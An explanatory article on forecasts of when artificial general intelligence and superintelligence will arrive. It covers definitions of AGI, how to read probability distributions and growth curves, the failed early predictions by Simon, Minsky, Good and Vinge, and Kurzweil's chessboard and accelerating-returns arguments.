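# Forecasts that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence will arrive within fifteen years

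## What these forecasts predict and how to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Researchers have predicted such machines since the 1950s. As of 2026, many researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies expect AGI, superintelligence or both within ten to fifteen years. Some also expect driverless cars and general-purpose robots to be common by then.

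People in the field call a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive a timeline, and timelines have shortened a great deal. In 2020, the middle estimate for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by an organisation that gives career advice. That was, however, two years later than the Metaculus estimate a year earlier. Some forecasters now give dates much nearer than 2033, and others still expect it to take decades. They differ partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they use the same word for different events.

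### What counts as arrival

No definition of AGI has general agreement. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests this is partly because many definitions come from companies that sell AI models, and a company's definition tends to get mixed up with the abilities of its best model. An early definition from 1997, quoted by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves unclear how much work counts as "most" and whether manual work such as plumbing is included.

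The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has a stricter test. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Metaculus uses four conditions, including general skill with robots. 80,000 Hours finds this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the robot condition could delay the date by years, yet a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

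Two forecasters can expect the same events but give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Suppose both expect AI to do most paid desk work in 2030, beat top experts at everything done on a screen in 2032, and control a robot body well in 2036. The one who uses OpenAI's wording and counts only desk work would predict AGI in 2030, while the one who uses the Metaculus conditions would predict it in 2036. A newspaper could mistake the six-year gap for a disagreement about what AI will be able to do and when.

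Even within a single survey, similar milestones can get very different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence", and 2116 for the full automation of labour. As 80,000 Hours remarks, occupations are just bundles of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. At the other extreme, *Pathways to AGI* reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested some models on sale have already reached a kind of AGI.

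Careful forecasters therefore name their milestone. Lifland and colleagues mostly forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They think this is likely in 2027. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Superintelligence is a more advanced milestone still. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, lists other end points that people have in mind, including the first large effect on the physical world and the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

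### When a capability exists and when people use it

Forecasts that use the same definition can still predict different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it becomes part of widely used products and when its effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

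The length of this gap is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into higher productivity across the sector, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months because people could use it over internet connections they already had. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption, which electric motors could not do. Physical work is harder to automate. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher whose views appear in Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027, but says that replacing physical labour at scale would first require better robots and then the manufacture of billions of them.

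### What AI can do in December 2026

AI test results go out of date quickly, so a forecast should start from current ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's latest tests the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, provided that the answer can be checked. They are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success rates are also lower in everyday research at an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks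 on their own) completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing certain infrastructure code, and people remain central to the research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats the gap between such figures and the benchmarks as proof that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. The gap is real, but the OpenAI agents' success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people at forecasting conventional questions, but do less well on conditional ones ("if this happens, how likely is that?").

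### A date is a spread of probabilities

A forecast given as a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A full forecast spreads probability over many years, as in this invented example from the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Chance that it arrives in that year or span |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% | 6% |
| 2029 | 21% | 11% |
| 2030 | 34% | 13% |
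| 2031 | 43% | 9% |
| 2032 | 50% | 7% |
| 2033 | 56% | 6% |
| 2034 | 61% | 5% |
| 2040 | 77% | 16% over six years |
| 2050 | 88% | 11% over ten years |

The median date is the year in which the middle column reaches 50%, here 2032. The mode, or most likely year, is the one with the largest entry in the right-hand column, here 2030. The 10% date, 2028, matters most to anyone whose precautions take two years to put in place. The remaining 12% of the probability falls after 2050 or on "never", so this forecast has no average date.

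The mode and median differ because AGI could be delayed for a very long time but cannot arrive before today. This forecaster considers 2030 the most likely year but gives a 66% chance that AGI will come later. The well-known scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a year-by-year story of superhuman AI, and many readers took its title for the date by which the team expected AGI. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

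The table also shows why a forecaster's date can move later without error or evasion. Suppose 2029 ends without AGI and nothing else has changed. The 21% probability for the years up to 2029 no longer applies, and the remaining 79% becomes the whole distribution. The new median is the year by which half of that 79%, or 39.5%, has accumulated. Adding the original 21% gives 60.5%, which the middle column reaches in 2034. The median has moved two years later purely because time has passed.

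### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires many forecasts with known results. AGI provides none, because it is a single event that, on most definitions, has not happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to a long and vague one. They also note that nobody knows whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to people with a record of accurate prediction in other fields.

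One outcome seldom refutes a probability, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but it can still count as evidence. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts of how much AI would be speeding up AI research by November. Even the most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more below 4%. METR then estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from its figures that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, and METR's range was wide. But if a rival model had given the same result a 40% chance, the odds in favour of the rival would now be at least ten times what they were before. Lifland and colleagues treated the result as evidence, shortening their timelines and looking for the fault in their model.

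Judging a forecast early is risky. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted how long the software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate would be by the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. In early March, after a new model had scored about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction was much too conservative, and guessed that the year-end figure would be more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, but it comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so it does not settle which guess was better.

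### Three shapes of growth

Most timelines rest on a curve that somebody has extended into the future. The commonest is exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals, as the grains do on the squares of the chessboard in a story that the inventor Ray Kurzweil likes to tell. If the quantity starts at N₀ and its doubling time is D, then after a time t it is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D).

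In superexponential growth the doublings themselves come faster and faster. If the first takes a time D and each later one takes a fraction r less than the one before, then n doublings take

T(n) = D × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r.

If the first doubling takes four months and r is 10%, ten doublings take 26 months, compared with 40 under plain exponential growth. Any number of doublings, however large, fits within 40 months, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity does that, so the formula can hold only for a while.

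S-shaped growth starts like an exponential and then levels off towards a ceiling K. With m for the moment when it reaches half the ceiling,

N(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/D)).

Forecasters get little warning that this curve will flatten. Three doubling times before its midpoint, it is only 11% below the exponential it resembles, a difference that measurement noise easily hides.

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic scale, on which moving up by the same distance always multiplies the value by the same amount. The step from 1 hour to 10 hours is therefore as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart, while superexponential growth bends above that line and S-shaped growth bends below it.

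The choice between these shapes can affect a forecast more than anything else in the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that people disagree strongly about whether the trend in task length is superexponential, and that this disagreement leads to vastly different forecasts. In a note quoted by the Longterm Wiki, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that this choice alone could move the forecast date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Project's model.

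Even on a plain exponential, small errors in the growth rate compound. If a quantity doubles every four months and a forecaster believes it doubles every five, after one year it will have grown 8-fold against an expected 5.3-fold, an error of a factor of 1.5. After five years it will have grown 32,768-fold against an expected 4,096-fold, an error of a factor of 8, and after ten years the factor is 64. Errors in dates grow more slowly. Going from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 6.2 doublings, which is 25 months at the true rate and 31 at the mistaken one. A forecast from such a curve may therefore be badly wrong about how capable AI will be in a given year but only months off about when it will reach a given level.

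Real estimates of the doubling time have changed by more than a month. METR's older figure was seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, and *METR Time Horizons* put the newer rate at tenfold a year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because the project had cut its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to about four.

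### If nobody slows down

Nearly all these forecasts depend on a condition that headlines tend to omit. Lifland and colleagues expect their AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Sarma and colleagues assume that investment and improvement will continue, but they list things that could stop them, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation.

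To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, the reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. For example, a forecast might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 if nothing slows development and a 20% chance if governments or companies slow it. A reader who puts the chance of a slowdown at 30% would then calculate an overall probability of 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%.

Forecasters can also affect the outcome they predict. Lifland and colleagues published their short timelines alongside a call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. If companies and governments acted on that call, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody could tell from that alone whether the forecast had been sound.

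## Early predictions of human-level machines, 1957 to 1993

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI for 2032, but the dates given in several older forecasts have passed. Five researchers made the best-known ones between 1957 and 1993, and sceptics often cite the failure of those forecasts as a reason to ignore forecasters today.

### Herbert Simon

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also expected a computer to write music that critics found aesthetically valuable, and most theories in psychology to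 take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Simon (1998) told a correspondent that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, although some later readers connected the two.

Newell and Simon argued that computers had begun to solve problems for which nobody had a method of calculation. The programs used heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising answers. One program had learned to tell two written characters apart, another designed small electric motors, a third played fair checkers, and Newell and Simon's own program found proofs in logic. Simon warned the audience that there were still very few such examples.

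The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction also missed its ten-year deadline. The music prediction was too vague to score, since a judge had already told Simon that one computer's compositions were aesthetically interesting. Most theories in psychology still do not take the form of programs.

In 1965, Herbert Simon gave a date for human-level AI as a whole. His book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* predicted that within twenty years, by 1985, machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which proved wrong under any interpretation.

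### Marvin Minsky

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a vaguer prediction in his textbook *Computation* (1967), writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". AGIRecord, a website that collects such predictions, takes a generation to mean thirty years and so counts this one as having failed in 1997. The quoted sentence includes no calculation to support the date.

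The magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) reported Minsky as saying that in three to eight years (1973 to 1978) there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". He reportedly said it would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later would reach genius level by educating itself.

Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. The article is careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspell the name of Shakey, the robot it is about. Many of the other AI researchers Darrach interviewed thought the timetable wishful and commonly asked for 15 years instead, but that later date, 1985, also turned out to be wrong.

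### I. J. Good

In one of his two forecasts, the British statistician I. J. Good guessed that a human-level machine would arrive in 1978, "for what it is worth" (*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, 1962). He estimated the machine's cost from the number of neurons in the human cortex, about ten billion, but gave no similar basis for the year. He also argued that the last steps would be short. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million of those years had been in human form. Good reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a baby's at many times the cost, and Newton's for a little more.

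Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) said it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which puts his median date no later than 2000. He defined such a machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

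Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Good had called it "more probable than not" that someone would, which may mean a probability only slightly above 50%, so one miss is weak evidence against his claim. His description of the machine has proved more accurate than his date. He expected a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel, learned through positive and negative reinforcement, and was very skilled with language. Today's language models fit that description well, except that he thought the artificial neurons might communicate by miniature radio, and theirs do not.

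### Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge

By the late 1980s forecasters could extrapolate from decades of improvement in computer hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how long computers would need to match the raw computing power of the human brain. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gives Moravec's estimate as 10 to 40 years and says most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with it. The range runs from 1998 to 2028 if counted from 1988, or from 2002 to 2032 if counted from the workshop. The forecast covers only hardware, and whether it has come true depends on how much computing a brain does. One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might be ten billion times too weak.

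In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that within thirty years, or by 2023, humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. The main text gave a window for its creation: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In 2003 Vinge added a note that the window still seemed reasonable.

Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of hardware, but he did not think hardware would be enough. He expected many false starts with the software, so that the machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He thought the strongest argument against the forecast was that people might never learn to organise that much computing power. His thirty years ended in March 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but his window stays open until 2030. That date and the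 end of Moravec's range are close to the dates many forecasters now give, and nobody can yet count either as a failure.

### Why the earliest forecasts failed

Simon, Newell and Minsky based their predictions on real successes. Newell and Simon's logic program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on the foundations of mathematics, and a successor solved puzzles about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Tasks like these have a small set of symbols, exact rules and a clear test of success, so a computer can make a lot of progress by searching through the permitted moves. Because people find proofs much harder than recognising a chair or following a story, it seemed natural that a machine that could prove theorems would soon do these easier things too.

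In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in several branches of AI research. Newell and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. A geometry program found an elegant proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around the year 300. The geometry program's creator predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

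In machine translation, the clearest case, researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries but did not achieve good translations, even though American government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few left were very hard.

Shakey could find a block on a platform, fetch a ramp, roll up it and push the block off, which looked like thinking to Darrach. The robot understood about 100 words of English. Darrach's article also contains an example of the everyday knowledge that computers lacked. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert were trying to teach a computer nursery rhymes, and Papert said it took a page of instructions to convey that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch.

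### A larger sample

Famous failed predictions are a biased sample, because people remember the boldest ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a much larger set. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an advanced AI organisation, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% chance. He did not adjust the date when the forecast was for a machine somewhat below or above human level.

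The predicted dates varied widely, commonly differing by fifty years. The main cluster, made up of 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones, put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these covered about the same length of time as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to estimates of when AI would arrive and that newer predictions might well have the same faults as older ones. They also rejected a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

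The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts pointed out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the data contained no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster reached the prediction, and their 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority". Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures by type of forecaster.

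| Forecasters | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups were small, but AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

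The sample also counted some surveys as single predictions and included duplicates. When AI Impacts cleaned it up for the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, only 65 entries were left. Armstrong's midpoint rule could mislead, since it can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though people who say these probably mean much the same. In the cleaned data, predictions from before and after 2000 had similar time horizons. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, and all were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

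AI Impacts also found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie fits this pattern. It covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions of the period, and most of them apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so the confident statements of Simon and Minsky were not representative of their field.

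### "It has always been twenty years away"

Forecasts have not always put human-level AI twenty years away, though many people believe they have and conclude that it still is, and always will be, that far off. Only 34 of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions (36%) put it 16 to 25 years away. The predicted distance has also changed recently, with the Metaculus estimate falling since 2020.

Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow. If AGI arrives in 2035, someone who has said "twenty years" every year since 1957 will have been wrong in 1957, 1975 and 1995 but right in 2015. For the same reason, the similarity between failed and pending predictions proves little. A prediction made in 2012 for 2032 has not yet had time to fail, unlike one made in 1970 for 1990.

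A reader who throws out every expert's date still needs some estimate. A crude one comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened yet. After n years without success, it puts the chance of success within the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1).

Simon spoke 69 years ago, so the rule gives a chance of 15/85, or about 18%, for the next fifteen years. Decades of failure alone therefore do not bring the probability close to zero. The rule treats every year alike and so ignores the enormous growth in computing power since 1957, which is a reason to think the figure is too low.

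The early predictions give good reason to distrust an expert's unsupported opinion. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research into expertise, which finds that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of AGI have neither advantage. Few people knew more about AI in 1957 than Simon and Newell, but their knowledge did not help them predict dates. A forecast deserves more trust if it breaks the question into parts and makes interim predictions that others can check.

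Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", or progress from sustained work and money, from insight, which is much harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when a major problem will be solved. Forecasts based on hardware trends, such as Vinge's, assume that AGI will come from grind, so they need a separate argument that no major new idea is missing.

Sceptics have also been wrong about what machines would eventually do. Dreyfus was right that Simon's dates were far too early, but he also argued that digital computers could not handle ambiguity or pick out what matters as people do. He thought significant progress on large areas of intelligent behaviour would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. Within five years, a chess program was beating some gifted amateurs. The neural networks that now translate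 between languages are loosely based on the brain but run on digital computers.

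## Ray Kurzweil and the second half of the chessboard

Vinge and Moravec expected human-level machines because computers kept getting faster. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, turned the same observation into a general law of technological progress. He has used it since the 1990s to predict human-level AI by about 2029, and later a much larger upheaval, the "singularity", around 2045. Kurzweil built commercial speech recognition systems and a reading machine for blind people. He began collecting data on technological trends because inventions take years to finish, and he wanted his to suit the world as it would be by then.

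### The rice story

Kurzweil explains exponential growth with a story about the inventor of chess. An emperor offers the inventor any reward he likes, and he asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on up to the 64th. The emperor thinks the request is modest and agrees.

The first n squares together hold 2^n − 1 grains, so the first half of the board holds 2^32 − 1, or 4,294,967,295. At Kurzweil's figure of ten grains per square inch, they would cover about a tenth of a square mile, the size of a large field. The whole board holds 2^64 − 1 grains, about 18 quintillion, which would cover the Earth twice over, including the oceans. In one version of the story the emperor goes bankrupt, and in another the inventor is beheaded.

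In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil wrote that the speed and capacity of computers had doubled about 32 times since the first ones were built in the 1940s. By this count, computing had finished the first half of the chessboard, where the emperor could still supply the grain, and was about to enter the second. He had made the comparison in a June 1995 speech, published as *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), which put the halfway point in 1995 and the 64th square in 2040.

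Kurzweil's count of doublings was always rough. He gave about 32 in both 1995 and 1999, and "slightly more than 32" in 2001. At the rate he used in the speech, one doubling every 18 months, the count should have risen by four between 1995 and 2001.

### The law of accelerating returns

The story shows the effect of repeated doubling, but it doesn't explain why computing power should keep doubling. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that it will because people use each generation of a technology to make the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that use the previous ones, so better chips speed up the design of the next ones. As the technology becomes more useful, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds progress further. He thinks biological evolution follows the same law, and that it therefore took billions of years to produce the first cells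 but only hundreds of thousands to produce modern humans.

A short model in the essay puts this into mathematics. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV.

Together these give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. He then adds the amount of money N spent on computing, which itself grows exponentially:

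dW/dt = bNV.

Now the rate of growth also grows exponentially, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip, since it has time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly than a true double exponential.)

He compared the idea with data on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his reckoning, the computing speed that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. The curve he fitted to the data is

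calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve the doubling time falls from 2.2 years in 1950 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. The data may support the curve so far, but they cannot show that the acceleration Kurzweil's later dates depend on will continue.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

To turn the curve into a date for human-level AI, Kurzweil estimated how much computing a brain does. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023. Kurzweil thought the exact figure mattered little, because at the 2001 rate of growth an error of a factor of 100 would move the date by only about six years. Later forecasters who repeated the calculation reached very different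 totals.

He also wrote that hardware would not be enough without the right software, which he expected researchers to get by copying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from his 2005 book. Brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year, databases of scans were doubling in size about as fast, and researchers were quickly turning new data into working models of parts of the brain. Kurzweil concluded that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he showed understanding of the brain was growing quickly but never worked out how many years the remaining understanding would take.

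The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation, which runs as follows.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. Each year's new computers will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. Ten billion human brains at about 10^16 each also come to 10^26, so each year's new machines will match the whole human race.
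4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26, and a year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil calls the fourth stage the singularity because he does not think the third would expand human intelligence profoundly enough. A sceptical book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes him as saying that by then people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

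The 2045 date has much weaker support than 2029. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear why machines equal to the whole human race would not transform the world in the 2030s if machines a billion times more powerful would do so in 2045. Kurzweil could have chosen a multiple of a thousand or a trillion and gotten a different year. The calculation also requires $1,000 to buy a billion times more computing in the mid-2040s than in the early 2030s. That is thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months, which is faster than any growth in his twentieth-century data.

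### Finding the middle of the board

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took up the chessboard in 2011. Their book *Race Against the Machine* argues that computers had started to do work that only people could do before, and that this was hurting many people's wages and jobs. They wanted to know whether business computing had reached the second half of the board. In a passage that the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2011) quotes, they admit that nobody can answer precisely but offer an estimate. They start in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis first listed information technology as a category of business investment, and assume a doubling every 18 months. A slide from McAfee's later talk *The Second Machine Age* gives the whole calculation:

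1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw Google's self-driving car, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson and instant machine translation as early products of the second half.

Each number in the sum could easily have been different. The starting year, 1958, is when a change was made in American statistics, and computers had existed for well over a decade by then. The 18 months come from Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, but accounts of the interval vary. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Kurzweil's 1999 book, gave it as two years. Kurzweil said in 1995 that Moore had revised it from 24 months to 18, but in 2001 he gave Moore's figure as 24. The table shows the sum with other starting years.

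| Start of the count | Halfway if doubling takes 18 months | Halfway if doubling takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1890, first automated US census | 1938 | 1954 |
| 1943, Britain's code-breaking computer Colossus | 1991 | 2007 |
| 1958, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's choice | 2006 | 2022 |
| 1965, about when Moore made his observation | 2013 | 2029 |

Counting from Brynjolfsson and McAfee's starting year with the longer doubling time puts the middle of the chessboard in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that year, so the date would have looked just as prophetic. Kurzweil says the doubling of computing goes back to the machines of the 1890 census. Counting from then with an 18-month doubling time puts the middle in 1938, before anyone had a working programmable computer.

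The answer also depends on which quantity is doubling. A 2026 newsletter essay, *The second half of the chessboard*, applies the story to the length of tasks that AI can finish and warns that governments and companies are not ready for the second half. According to the essay, OpenAI's GPT-2 could handle tasks in 2019 that take a person a few seconds. If that means three seconds, METR's latest figure of 27 hours is 15 doublings later, and AI has only reached the 16th square. The second half would begin with tasks that take one person about 1,800 working years, which would be far too late to start preparing.

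### Does the second half matter?

Exponential growth has no special midpoint. Every square of the board holds one more grain than all the earlier squares together: the 10th has 512 against 511, and the 33rd has 4,294,967,296 against 4,294,967,295. An adviser could therefore have told the emperor at the 10th square that the amounts so far would soon look small, and been as right as an adviser who said so at the 33rd. There is also no reason to think that computing will double 64 times and then stop.

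The emperor does get into trouble late in the story, though, because his supply of rice is limited. Fixed thresholds matter in technology too. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years during the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. The number doubled twice in each period, but the public noticed only the second rise.

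The same can happen with work. Suppose a machine can do a job for $30,720 an hour, a person does it for $30, and the machine's cost halves every year. For nine years employers have no reason to buy the machine. In the tenth year it costs the same as the person, and three years later it costs less than $4, so after a decade with no effect on jobs, the machine replaces people within about three years.

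Late doublings can thus matter far more than early ones, as Kurzweil says. But the timing depends on when the curve crosses a human level of cost or skill, and counting squares from 1943 or 1958 cannot locate that point. Kurzweil at least tries to locate it with his estimate for the brain, which is therefore a better argument than the chessboard.

### More computing and more ability

A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy questions whether exponential growth in computing leads to similar growth in what computers can do. When it was written, computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades. That is 33 doublings, enough to pass the middle of the chessboard, yet the post describes the effect on society as gradual. Its main example is computer chess. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent wins about 64% of the time. The Elo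 ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially.

The post suggests that designing better AI may be like chess. If so, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would fizzle, because each gain in a machine's intelligence would add less and less to its skill at improving the next machine. Intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

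The chess evidence is real, but it depends partly on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. The steady climb also took programs from losing to amateurs to beating every human player, and for a human champion, being overtaken mattered more than the shape of the curve. Still, the post is right that a forecaster needs evidence on how ability responds to computing, which a chart of computing per dollar does not supply.

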